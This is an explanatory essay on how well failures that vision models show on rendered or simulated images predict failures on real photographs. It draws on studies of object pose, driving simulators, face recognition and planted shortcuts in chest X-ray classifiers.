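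The finding on scale has more support. Vishniakov and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs and found that ConvNeXt was more robust than ViT when both were trained on labelled images. The rendered test shrank one object in a kitchen instead of resizing the whole image, and it used Swin instead of ViT, but its result was in the same direction.

For pose, the closest evidence from real images is the ImageNet-X comparison, where ConvNeXt and ViT had similar error ratios. Those photographs differ in many ways besides pose, so the comparison can't show whether ConvNeXt handles real top views better than Swin. Answering that would require testing both networks on photographs of the same objects taken from 45 degrees and from above.

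## Whether the worst poses and individual failures carry over

After learning that a model does worse on top views, someone may want to know which top views and which pictures it will get wrong. A rendering tool can list them, and people draw three different claims from such a list.

One photograph of a scene can refute a prediction that the model will fail on that scene. The claim that the model does badly when the camera is within 20 degrees of straight overhead covers a whole region of poses. It holds if the failure rate on photographs is higher inside the region than outside, even if the renderer is wrong about many single images. A ranking of the ten worst poses requires the most accurate rendering, because the renderer must reproduce the differences between bad poses, which may be only a few points.

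A simple way to check a rendered list of the k worst poses is to calculate what fraction of them are also among the k worst in photographs. Two unrelated lists drawn from n poses share k²/n poses on average. For lists of ten drawn from 100 poses, that average is one, and two random lists share four or more less than 1% of the time. Four shared poses would therefore be good evidence that renders help identify the worst poses in photographs, though the other six on the rendered list would still be wrong. This check would require photographing all 100 poses often enough to rank them, and the available checks on real images mostly cover single scenes.

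### Ten scenes per object, rebuilt in a studio

The studio experiment by Leclerc and colleagues most directly tests whether a model's result on a single rendered image predicts its result on the matching photograph. They used household objects from YCB, a standard robotics research set that comes with matching meshes, and others they bought and scanned. They adjusted the shininess and roughness of the meshes by hand and copied the studio's lighting into the virtual room. For each object, they rebuilt and photographed ten rendered scenes, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified.

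The classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Half of the chosen renders were failures, so chance agreement would have been 50%, however hard the photographs were. The 85% agreement is the best evidence that a failure on a good render usually means a failure on a photograph of the same scene.

Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, and lower for metal ones, such as the hammer and the drill. This fits the known difficulty of scanning shiny surfaces, but ten photographs per object are too few to confirm the link. Even if the bowl had matched in all ten scenes and the hammer in only six, two equally reliable objects would differ that much about 9% of the time. Leclerc and colleagues say a more comprehensive study would be needed to confirm that better textures would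 help.

The good results for the bowl and the mug are surprising because ResNet-18 had scored much lower on renders of these two objects than on ImageNet's photographs of bowls and mugs. If poor rendering had caused those gaps, ResNet-18 should have succeeded on many of the failed scenes when they were recreated in the studio with a real bowl. If both comparisons used the same two objects, much of the gap probably came from comparing one particular bowl with 50 different ones.

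The agreement may look better in this experiment than it would in an ordinary audit, for two reasons. Leclerc and colleagues don't say how they picked the five successes and five failures, and the render and photograph would agree more often on clear-cut cases than on borderline ones. They also counted only whether the answer was right, so if the classifier called a mug a bucket in the render and a pill bottle in the photograph, that would count as a match.

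### What 85% agreement leaves out

The 85% is an average of two rates. The *positive predictive value* is the share of rendered successes that also succeed as photographs, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of rendered failures that also fail as photographs. The experiment had equal numbers of rendered successes and failures, so both rates could be 85%, or one could be 100% and the other 70%.

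The share of real failures that the simulator finds depends on both predictive values and on how many scenes it flags. Suppose both values are 85% and an auditor renders 1,000 scenes.

| Scenes the simulator flags | Flagged scenes that fail in reality | Unflagged scenes that fail in reality | Share of real failures flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 300 | 255 | 105 | 71% |
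| 500 | 425 | 75 | 85% |

Most of the auditor's 100 flags are correct, but the simulator misses 135 of the 220 real failures. The model fails on 22% of the real scenes, more than twice the 10% estimated from the renders. The simulator finds 85% of the real failures only in the last row, where half of the scenes are failures, as in the studio experiment.

So an auditor with a small budget for photographs should spend some of it on a random sample of unflagged scenes, to see how much the simulator misses. If photographs of 50 such scenes produce no failures, the failure rate among unflagged scenes is probably below 6%. In the first row that rate is 15%, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly contain some failures.

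### Failed photographs recreated as renders

Alcorn and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from photographs to renders. They collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of their 30 objects, and rendered their own meshes in the same poses. The classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the renders when the photograph looked unusual for ImageNet, compared with about 55% when it looked ordinary.

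Alcorn and colleagues conclude that bad poses carry over to the real world, but they started from real failures and checked whether the renders failed too. An auditor starts with a failed render and needs to know whether the photograph will fail. The rates measured in these two directions can differ widely. If a renderer were so poor that the classifier failed on every render, it would score 100% on their check, but its failures would not help predict which photographs the classifier gets wrong.

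The 98.3% should be compared with a baseline failure rate. For the median object in the same paper, the classifier got only 3.09% of random poses right, so almost any random render would also have failed. This comparison is imperfect because random poses include many distant views. A better baseline would be the failure rate for renders of unusual photographs that the classifier got right, but the check included only misclassified photographs.

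The ordinary-looking photographs are more informative. About 55% of their renders failed, compared with 17% of the ordinary views that Alcorn and colleagues had used to check their meshes. Some of what made those photographs hard therefore carried over to the renders. But nearly half of the failures disappeared, presumably because their causes, perhaps an odd paint job or a reflection, were missing from the mesh. A test that varies only the pose can't find such failures.

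Alcorn and colleagues also ran a check that didn't start from failures. For 17 other objects, they found photographs of the exact product, such as a 2014 Mercedes, then removed the object from each photograph and put a render in its place in the same pose. The classifier gave the same top answer for both images in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%). This standard is stricter than the one in the studio, because the two answers had to be the same one of 1,000 categories. Pose and background were nearly identical within each pair, so most of the 16 mismatches probably come from the rendering.

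Inception-v3 recognised a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella when they were filmed in their usual poses, but misclassified all four in some frames filmed from unusual angles. This shows that real objects also have poses that cause misclassification. But the paper gives no failure rate for the videos, and nobody rendered the same angles to test whether a simulator would have predicted the misclassified frames.

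Predictions about single images also depend on how accurately the photographer recreates the scene. Starting from renders that the classifier got right, Alcorn and colleagues changed one pose parameter at a time and recorded the smallest change that caused a failure. Typical values were 8 degrees of pitch, 9 degrees of roll, 10 degrees of yaw, or a sideways shift of two pixels. Placing the object 8 degrees off can therefore cause a failure where the render predicted success, even if the rendering is perfect. Predictions of failure are less sensitive to such errors in this part of pose space, because most neighbouring poses also fail.

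### When several classifiers fail on the same render

Alcorn and colleagues' best-known figures on transfer measure how often failures carry over from one model to another, not from renders to photographs. For each object, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on the same renders. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

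All three classifiers learned from the same photographs and received the same renders, so a crudely modeled underside on the school bus could mislead all of them. Testing more classifiers on the same renders can't expose such a flaw. The figures are also weak evidence that the chosen poses were unusually hard. In another experiment in the paper, AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified were hardly worse for AlexNet than random ones.

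The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more useful because it includes a comparison. On the 13 objects it could be expected to recognize, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence. Many of the same renders were clearly hard for both systems. Distance from the camera may explain part of this overlap, because Inception-v3's successes were mostly close-ups.

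For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects in 180 random rotations each. For each object, they selected one rotation that EfficientNet, a strong classifier, got right and, for 45 of the objects, one that it got wrong. They then tested five other image classifiers on choosing between the correct name and a wrong one. Accuracy averaged 80.0% on the rotations EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

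Difficulty carries over from one classifier to another, at least on renders. People with unlimited time did about equally well on both groups, so the harder renders still showed enough of the object to identify it. But the classifiers may have been misled by flaws in the meshes that don't bother people.

### A small car on two tracks

A driving experiment has many more matched real and simulated trials, but it tests whole runs instead of single images and varies the picture instead of the pose. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track, and a copy of both in the Unity game engine. Three kinds of neural network steered the car from its camera images. The researchers trained each kind twice, once on real images and once on simulated ones, so the matched runs compare two networks with the same design rather than the same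 trained network in both settings.

All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then altered the camera images in the same way in both worlds while the car was moving. They used 19 corruptions, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each, for 285 matched pairs of laps. Another 36 pairs tested *adversarial attacks*, which are patterns calculated to make a particular network steer the wrong way.

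Each lap received a severity score. A clean lap scored 0. A lap on which the car left the track but recovered scored 2 to 6, and one on which it left for good scored 11 to 15, with higher scores for leaving earlier.

| Change to the images | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruptions | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial attacks | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

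Stocco and colleagues write that corruptions caused more frequent and more severe failures in reality than in simulation. Their counts support the claim about severity much better than the claim about frequency. The car failed on 206 of the 285 real laps and nearly as many simulated ones, 197. But it left the track for good on 191 real laps and only 152 simulated ones. In the simulator, the car often recovered from mistakes that ended the run on the real track.

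The researchers suggest that noisy camera images, changing light and the delay before the wheels respond all make real driving harder. Other measurements fit this explanation. On unaltered laps, the simulated and real cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles, but the real car followed a less smooth path. Similar network outputs in simulation and reality therefore don't guarantee that the car will end up in the same place.

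For attacks the direction was reversed, probably because an attack depends on a precise pattern, which noise in real images can disrupt. The zero in the last column exaggerates this reversal, because the DAVE-2 network failed as badly as the scale allows in all 12 of its attack pairs, both simulated and real, so its real laps could not have scored worse. The difference comes from the other two networks. Chauffeur, for example, failed under attack on eight of its 12 simulated laps and on none of its real ones.

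The simulator was better at predicting whether the car would fail than the 58% suggests. By a rough count from the paper's tables, about nine in ten simulated failures under corruption were also failures on the real track. The real car failed on 72% of all corrupted laps, so a simulated failure was informative, but less so than the nine-in-ten rate alone implies. Simulated successes were less reliable, since 25 of the 86 that the researchers followed up failed on the real track.

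The simulator could also help identify which successes might not carry over to the real track. Stocco and colleagues ran each network many times on the same image, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and used the spread of its outputs to measure uncertainty. Of the 42 simulated successes with above-median uncertainty, 21 failed on the real track, compared with 4 of the other 44. Testing only the 42 more uncertain cases would have saved about 13 hours of driving but missed four of the 25 failures.

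The design has two limits. First, the researchers drove each altered condition only once in each world, so nobody knows how often two real laps under the same condition would have received the same score. Some of the 42% of mismatches may therefore be ordinary variation. Second, the fog and snow were filters applied to the image. The experiment shows how failures under a filter carry over from a simulated car to a real one, but it did not test whether the filter resembles fog.

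### Why the worst-looking pose is usually better than it looks

The tests so far used scenes that someone picked or sampled at random. Searching for the worst case adds another problem, because the search selects the poses where the renderer's errors hurt performance most.

Suppose a model is right on exactly 70% of photographs in each of 100 poses, so no pose is worse than any other. Suppose too that rendering shifts the score in each pose by a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of 100 such draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-scoring pose in the renders will show about 45% accuracy. That pose scored lowest because it had the most unfavourable rendering error, so an auditor who photographs it will find 70% accuracy.

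Testing more poses makes this worse. The worst-looking pose would score about 55% in a test of ten poses, 38% in a test of 1,000 and 31% in a test of 10,000, even though the model is the same.

If the poses truly differ in accuracy, the search finds some real weakness along with the rendering error. The next table varies the true spread in accuracy among 100 poses, while the rendering error stays at 10 points and the average accuracy at 70%.

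| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Worst-looking pose, on renders | The same pose, on photographs | Poses shared by the two lists of the worst ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 45% | 70% | no true worst ten |
| 10 points | 35% | 52% | about 5 |
| 15 points | 25% | 39% | about 6 |

In the lower two rows, the auditor correctly identifies a bad pose but misjudges how bad it is. In the middle row, simulated and real accuracy correlate at about 0.7 across poses, which many researchers would call good, yet about half of the poses on the simulated list are not among the worst on real images.

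Sampling poses at random avoids the problem. In the flat example, the errors of 100 random poses would nearly cancel, and the average on renders would typically be within a point or two of 70%. This works only if the errors have no common direction, because a gap that lowers every score would also lower the average.

A retest helps only if some of its errors differ from those in the first test. Rendering the same mesh again in the same pose reproduces the same flaw. A different mesh of the same kind of object, or a different renderer, will share some flaws and not others. If half of the variance in the error is common to both renderers, the pose that showed 45% in the first would show about 57% in the second, still 13 points too low. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use renderers, describes several attacks that researchers created in one rendering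 program and tested in others. An attack that also succeeds in the other programs is less likely to depend on a quirk of the first, but the test objects usually have the same shape and surface as the originals.

Testing on new meshes matters even more after a model has been retrained to fix its failures, because a retest on the original meshes can make a mostly unsolved problem look solved. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on bad poses of their 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects held out of the training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

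Reporting results by region instead of by single pose also reduces the effect. Suppose the auditor divides the 100 equal poses into ten regions before the test. If the rendering errors vary independently from pose to pose, averaging cancels most of them, and the worst-looking region will show about 65%, close to the truth. If every pose in a region shares the same error, as might happen when a crude underside spoils all views from below, averaging won't remove it, and the worst region will show about 55%.

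Some search methods already look for regions. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes an earlier method, ViewFool, which looks for a distribution of bad viewpoints and favours broad distributions over narrow ones. Leclerc and colleagues instead colour each part of an object's surface by the classifier's accuracy on renders that show that part. The bottom rim of their mug was associated with high accuracy, which they treat as a hypothesis to test on real images. That is the right way to treat a region noticed only after seeing the results. A fair test would be to photograph random poses from both inside and outside the region.

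### Whether current models still fail on unusual poses

Inception-v3 and AlexNet are long out of date, so their failures may not matter for an audit today. Ollikka and colleagues tested more recent systems on their rotated objects, including models that take both images and text. The results below are in percent correct.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
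| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The image classifiers still had serious trouble with unusual poses, while Gemini nearly matched people. To check whether the renders themselves were the problem, the researchers also turned the objects only 10 degrees from upright, and the five classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100%. The renders were therefore good enough near the upright pose, though not necessarily from other sides.

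The classifiers score lower on these poses than they would on random ones. EfficientNet misclassified almost half of the rotated images, but it fails on only 14.5% of random poses. Weighting its failures and successes to match that rate would raise the five classifiers' average accuracy from 67% to about 76%. Neither figure is comparable with Inception-v3's 3.09%, because choosing between two names is far easier than choosing among 1,000.

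Newer work shows that many systems still have this weakness. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), a method that generates several views of an object and keeps the most typical-looking one raised accuracy on rendered objects from 12.0% to 62.0% at the worst viewpoints. The method also improved accuracy on frames from real videos, which is some evidence that viewpoint caused failures there too. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), performance at extreme viewpoints dropped much more for some models than for others. DINOv3 was generally the best model but was one of the worst for coat racks and guitar stands. A list of bad viewpoints made with one kind of object may therefore be wrong for another.

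The most recent evidence uses photographs, though for a different task. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tests five models that use a set of photographs to work out where each camera stood. One test turned three of twelve upright photographs sideways, and the other used sets that contained naturally sideways photographs. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell for every model in both tests. VGGT-Ω was the most robust both times, losing 0.03 with the artificial turns and 0.04 with the natural ones. The loss differed more between tests for MapAnything (0.18 artificial, 0.29 natural) and Depth Anything 3 (0.36 artificial, 0.29 natural). The natural photographs came from only four scenes, but as with factor effects, the sign of the effect carried over better than its size.

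Large general models also have trouble judging how an object is turned, which is a different skill from naming it. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored from 34.6% to 97.9% on tasks ranging from noticing a rotation to estimating its angle. *Every9D-22M* (2026) reports that the best existing general model estimated the orientation of real everyday objects to within 30 degrees only 23.8% of the time, or 47.4% when the scoring allowed for symmetrical objects.

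So unusual poses remain a reasonable thing to test, but the old failure rates can't be used to estimate a current model's. Gemini's 2024 result already shows that some models had lost most of the weakness on one rendered test. An auditor who wants to check a newer model against photographs also needs photographs that include unusual poses. *Every9D-22M* reports that models trained on a wide range of viewpoints did considerably worse on ImageNet3D, a benchmark that favours models biased towards the angles people usually photograph. On such photographs, a model that is seriously weak on unusual poses could look better than one that isn't.

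## From a factor effect to reliance on a hidden cue

A list of bad poses doesn't explain why the model fails in them. Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 did worse on renders that showed the inside of a mug, and they suspected that this was because the mug had no coffee in it. If they were right, the classifier may also misclassify empty mugs in real photos.

They varied the mixture of water, milk and coffee in the rendered mug at viewpoints that showed the inside. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of those viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and it predicted "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle" more often as water or milk replaced the coffee.

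An auditor needs four premises to get from this result to a claim about photographs.

1. The change to the scene altered only the cue (here, the liquid).
2. The model's result changed.
3. The model handles the cue in renders as it does in photographs.
4. The cue goes with the label in the real training data.

If all four premises hold, the model relies on the cue in real images. Premise 4 makes the cue a shortcut. An auditor who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, can be only about 41% sure that all four hold.

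### Whether only the cue changed

Adding coffee to a rendered mug takes one setting, but it darkens the inside, hides part of the inner wall and adds a reflective surface. The classifier might respond to any dark disc inside a pale ring. An auditor could check by rendering a flat, dark disc instead of the coffee. If the disc had the same effect, the cue would be a dark interior, and the prediction for real mugs would change, because the classifier should then have no trouble recognizing an empty mug with a black glaze inside.

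An auditor could easily misread such a change, as the test with 408 panoramic backgrounds shows. A classifier that relied on typical surroundings should recognise a mug best indoors, but indoor scenes were among ResNet-18's worst. To check whether clutter was the reason, Leclerc and colleagues ran an edge-detection filter over the backgrounds and found that the classifier misclassified the mug more often against those with more edges. Swapping the background had changed the type of place, the clutter and the light, which comes from the panorama. An auditor who tested only whether the background affects accuracy would have found a large effect and might have attributed it to reliance on context.

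Context may still affect the classifier's answers. Its second most common answer was "birdhouse" when the background was a pond and "traffic light" when it was a sidewalk, although neither scene contained such an object. To separate the effects of context, lighting and the number of edges, an auditor could light the mug with one panorama while showing another behind it, and compare kitchens with other places that have as many edges.

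This problem is worse when generative models edit the images. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) gives the example of removing a collapsed lung from chest X-rays while keeping the chest drain, the tube used to treat it. An existing editing method removed the drain too, because the generator had learned from X-rays in which the two usually occur together. Such an edit can't show whether a classifier relies on the drain. RadEdit therefore lets the tester mark one region to change and another that must stay the same. In a 3D scene the lung and the drain would be separate objects, so a renderer avoids this particular failure.

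A tester can also check each edit afterwards. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) generate altered versions of a photograph by changing one learned feature at a time. They count an edit only if the intended feature changed and the classifier's prediction changed too. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, they found 40 such edits for a feature labelled "tracks". The before-and-after images showed that the label was too broad, because the feature was a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the image. The check confirms that the intended feature changed, but it doesn't by itself show that everything else stayed the same.

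### How much the result changed

The figure of 20.7% depends on how many mixtures the test included, so it can suggest a very strong effect even if any one change of liquid rarely matters. Suppose there were 16 mixtures (an invented number), and that switching from the first to each of the others had an independent 10% chance of changing the classifier's answer. The answer would then be the same for all 16 at 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the viewpoints. Real mixtures differ by degrees, so their effects aren't independent, but adding mixtures can still lower the figure and never raise it.

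Some of the changes in prediction may have nothing to do with the liquid. ResNet-18 seldom recognised the mug even in easy renders, and when a classifier's top two scores are close, almost any alteration can swap them. Leclerc and colleagues do not report how often the prediction changes after an alteration of similar visual size that is unrelated to mugs, such as a differently coloured table. If it changed as often, the frequency of changes would not show a specific effect of the liquid. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their frequency, because random instability would not make "coffee mug" more likely when the mug contains coffee.

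### Overriding a feature and depending on it

Changing an object's surface had a much larger effect. Leclerc and colleagues put seven animal skins, including leopard and crocodile, on eight objects such as a teapot and a hammer. They changed only the surface, using renders that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original one. Accuracy fell by 90–95% with every skin, and the predicted labels usually matched the skin better than the shape. The pitcher was an exception. It was most often labelled "vase", perhaps because vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape.

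This was a rendered version of a well-known experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Classifiers mostly named the object the texture came from, and many researchers concluded that these models rely on texture. But putting an animal's skin on a teapot both removes the teapot's normal surface and adds evidence for an animal. The experiment doesn't show which of these caused the errors.

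Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) separated the two by removing information without adding a rival object (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*). They tested a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on 800 photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept after each change.

| Change to the photograph | Accuracy kept |
| --- | --- |
| A filter smooths away texture | 80% |
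| The picture is cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled | 83% |
| The picture is cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled | 28% |

The finer grid destroys the shapes of an object's parts, so this classifier seems to depend on those shapes much more than on texture. The 80% is probably too high, because by Burgert and colleagues' measures a nearly identical filter setting left about half of the texture in place, and they had mostly chosen photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the finer grid, so the dependence on small shapes isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

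The two results are compatible, because a leopard skin can override a teapot's shape even if the classifier could recognise the teapot without its own glaze. The rendered test therefore predicts errors on a leopard-print teapot, but it doesn't show that the classifier needs an ordinary surface. Rendering the teapot in plain grey would test that. Burgert and colleagues found that the texture in the older pictures also covered the background, which gave the classifier extra evidence for the texture's category. The 3DB renders avoid this fault because the skin covers only the object.

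### Whether the rendered cue works like the real one

Leclerc and colleagues did not repeat any of these three experiments in their real studio. The scenes they rebuilt there varied only in the object's pose and position. This test is too narrow to support their claim that the insights from 3DB transfer to the physical world.

Premise 3 can fail in either direction. If rendering spoils the features that normally identify a mug, such as the shading on the handle, the classifier has to rely mostly on the coffee, which will then matter more in renders than in photographs. If the rendered coffee looks unlike real coffee, it will matter less.

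Somebody could check this for the mug in an afternoon by photographing a real mug from 20 viewpoints, with coffee and then with water, and comparing the answers in each pair. If the answer were right with coffee and wrong with water at six viewpoints, and never the reverse, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time.

### Whether the cue goes with the label

Leclerc and colleagues looked through ImageNet and noticed that its coffee mugs usually contain coffee, but they give no count. A count would have to include other categories too, such as ImageNet's separate category for espresso. If, hypothetically, 70% of the mug photographs and 65% of the cup photographs showed coffee, the coffee would hardly help a classifier tell mugs from cups.

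A weak association can be enough, however. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people can't normally see, such as those left by JPEG compression. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how closely compression settings were associated with image categories. The value was only 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Models trained on the larger version were nevertheless more sensitive to compression, although minor differences in training may account for some of this.

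Their next experiment is a good example of how to test premise 4. They assigned each ImageNet category its own compression setting, applied that setting to a chosen share of the category's training photographs and gave the rest random settings. They then trained a new ResNet-50 for each share. As the share rose, compression interfered more with how the network classified a picture's content. When all the settings were random, a picture's compression was almost impossible to work out from the network's internal features. It was easier to work out with a network trained on the original photographs, so that network had learned something about compression from them.

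An auditor could do the same with coffee by training a classifier on photographs in which coffee is equally common in mugs, cups and buckets, and then repeating the rendered test. If the liquid still had the same effect, the association in the training data could not be the cause.

### Networks that saw few faces turned one way

A *planted weakness* is a fault that researchers deliberately train into a model to check whether a test finds it. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) used planted weaknesses to check a test based on rendered faces. They trained three networks on photographs of faces. The first learned from all of the roughly 491,000 photographs. For the second, they removed faces that software judged to be turned more than about 45 degrees to the negative side, and for the third, they removed those turned equally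 far to the positive side. Each removal took out about a tenth of the photographs.

They then rendered 25 artificial people. For each person, they paired a frontal image with images of the face turned up to 90 degrees either way. A face recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists should be high if both images show the same person. Plotting the average similarity against the angle gives one curve per network. The table shows the area between each weakened network's curve and the complete network's curve, which measures how much they differ.

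| Faces missing from training | Far to the negative side | Within about 45° of the front | Far to the positive side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Positive side | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Both networks' performance dropped most on the side missing from their training. This supports the claim that renders can reveal a known fault that comes from real training photographs.

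But the network without negative-side faces also lost 4.68 on the positive side, more than half of its loss on the filtered side. Less training data may explain part of this. The loss could also be a real weakness, because faces are nearly symmetrical and training on photographs of one side probably helps a network with the other. Ruiz and colleagues measured the effect of turning the head only on renders, not on photographs, so it is unclear whether an auditor who reported a fault on both sides would be right about both or only one.

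The comparison also required a network without the fault, which auditors usually lack. At full profile, the network trained without negative-side faces had similarity 0.18 lower than the complete network on the weak side and 0.10 lower on the other. An auditor with only the faulty network would see similarity fall on both sides, and the missing photographs would add only 0.08 to any left-right difference the complete network already had.

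Finding two faults out of two is a good start, but a method that finds such faults only 22% of the time would still find both in about 5% of attempts. The experiment also can't show how many reported faults would be false. Suppose an auditor tests 40 possible cues and the model relies on four of them. If the test flags 90% of the real cues and 10% of the others, it will report an average of 3.6 real cues and 3.6 false ones, so about half of the reported cues will be false.

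Success with head pose also does not mean that renders would reveal subtler cues. Ruiz and colleagues call pose one of the most reliable attributes for transfer, because software can measure it in photographs and an angle means the same thing in a render as in a photograph. They say that researchers have neglected checking simulated failures against real data because it is so hard.

Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) had asked a related question in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* by planting biases in rendered training sets. In one experiment, two older networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, learned 30 artificial faces only from the front and from 45 degrees to either side. VGG-16 then recognised every face at the angles in between, but AlexNet often failed. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs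 of 30 real people.

This shows that a bias can do similar harm in renders and photographs. But each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image, so no network trained on photographs was tested on renders, as it would be in an audit. *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition*, a 2018 follow-up, describes the earlier work as showing that networks behave similarly when trained on one medium and tested on the other, but the 2017 experiments include no such test. Kortylewski and colleagues call the check on photographs a proof of concept, not evidence that all their findings transfer.

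### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is something extra that a network has learned, unlike a missing viewpoint, which is a gap in its learning. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a shortcut in a set of small photographs from ten categories by putting a coloured square in the corner of some of the training pictures of dogs. The researchers then ran two complementary tests: dogs without the square, which removed the cue from the right category, and ships with the square, which added it to a wrong one. As they marked more of the training dogs, accuracy fell on both groups.

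Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, planted more realistic shortcuts. They trained three classifiers per task, varying the share of positive training pictures that contained the cue. At 50%, the cue gives no information about the diagnosis. They then used a generative model to add the cue to new pictures or remove it from them, and recorded how the classifier's confidence in the diagnosis changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for two cues in chest X-rays.

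| Cue and diagnosis | Share with the cue | Average change, ignoring direction | Fall when the cue is removed | Rise when the cue is added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

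The average change, ignoring direction, rises with the strength of the planted shortcut, as it should. But it is 0.12 for the classifier with no planted pacemaker shortcut, only slightly less than the 0.15 for the classifier with one. An auditor who measured 0.12 on a single classifier could easily report a shortcut that doesn't exist. Keeping the direction of each change mostly solves this problem, because opposite changes cancel, leaving averages of −0.01 and 0.02. The 20.7% for the mug also ignores direction.

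The direction of an effect doesn't always show whether a classifier relies on a cue. In a test with photographs of faces, where the planted cue for age was a smile, removing smiles lowered the balanced classifier's confidence by 0.09. Weng and colleagues show examples of edits that changed more than the smile, which may explain the drop. If so, premise 1 failed.

Pérez-García and colleagues added a control classifier that had less opportunity to learn the shortcut. For COVID-19, the shortcut arose because all positive X-rays came from one collection and all negative ones from another. The researchers edited the disease out of the positive X-rays, which made the correct answer "negative", but kept the hospital's markings. For collapsed lungs, they removed the collapse and kept the chest drain. The figures are accuracy in percent.

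| Classifier | Real test images | Edited images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, shortcut in training | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, control | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Collapsed lung, shortcut in training | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Collapsed lung, control | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The drop from 99.1% to 5.5% is strong evidence of a shortcut, because bad edits should have hurt the COVID-19 control too, and they didn't. The other control lost 12 points, which might come from flaws in the edits or from a milder reliance on drains. A control can't rule out a flaw that affects only the suspect classifier, but adding one to a rendered test takes little extra work. Leclerc and colleagues' experiment would be more convincing with a second classifier trained on mugs without coffee.

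### Why finding no effect proves little

If changing a cue in the renderer doesn't change the model's answers, the cue may be harmless, or it may be missing from the renders.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers. A simple classifier could often predict from these numbers alone how strongly a picture had been compressed or sharpened. It could predict the make of the camera better than chance even with 95% of the picture masked. These traces can also distort judgements about content, because a network produces more similar numbers for two pictures if they share the same processing.

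A renderer has no lens or sensor unless somebody simulates one, and it normally saves every image with the same settings. An auditor could therefore vary the pose, light and background without changing this cue. The same goes for watermarks and for the hospital markings in the COVID-19 data. Compression is easy to add after rendering, and 3DB has controls for such effects, but the auditor first has to suspect that the model relies on it.

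A test may show no effect even when the cue is present. If the model's accuracy is already near its floor, as ResNet-18's was with the mug, removing the cue cannot lower it much. The test may also change the cue in the less revealing direction. In Weng and colleagues' 75% condition, removing chest drains lowered confidence by only 0.01, but adding them raised it by 0.10. The classifier did use drains as a shortcut. The probability that it scored a random positive X-ray above a random negative one was 0.87 when drains went with the diagnosis as in training, but only 0.73 when they did not.

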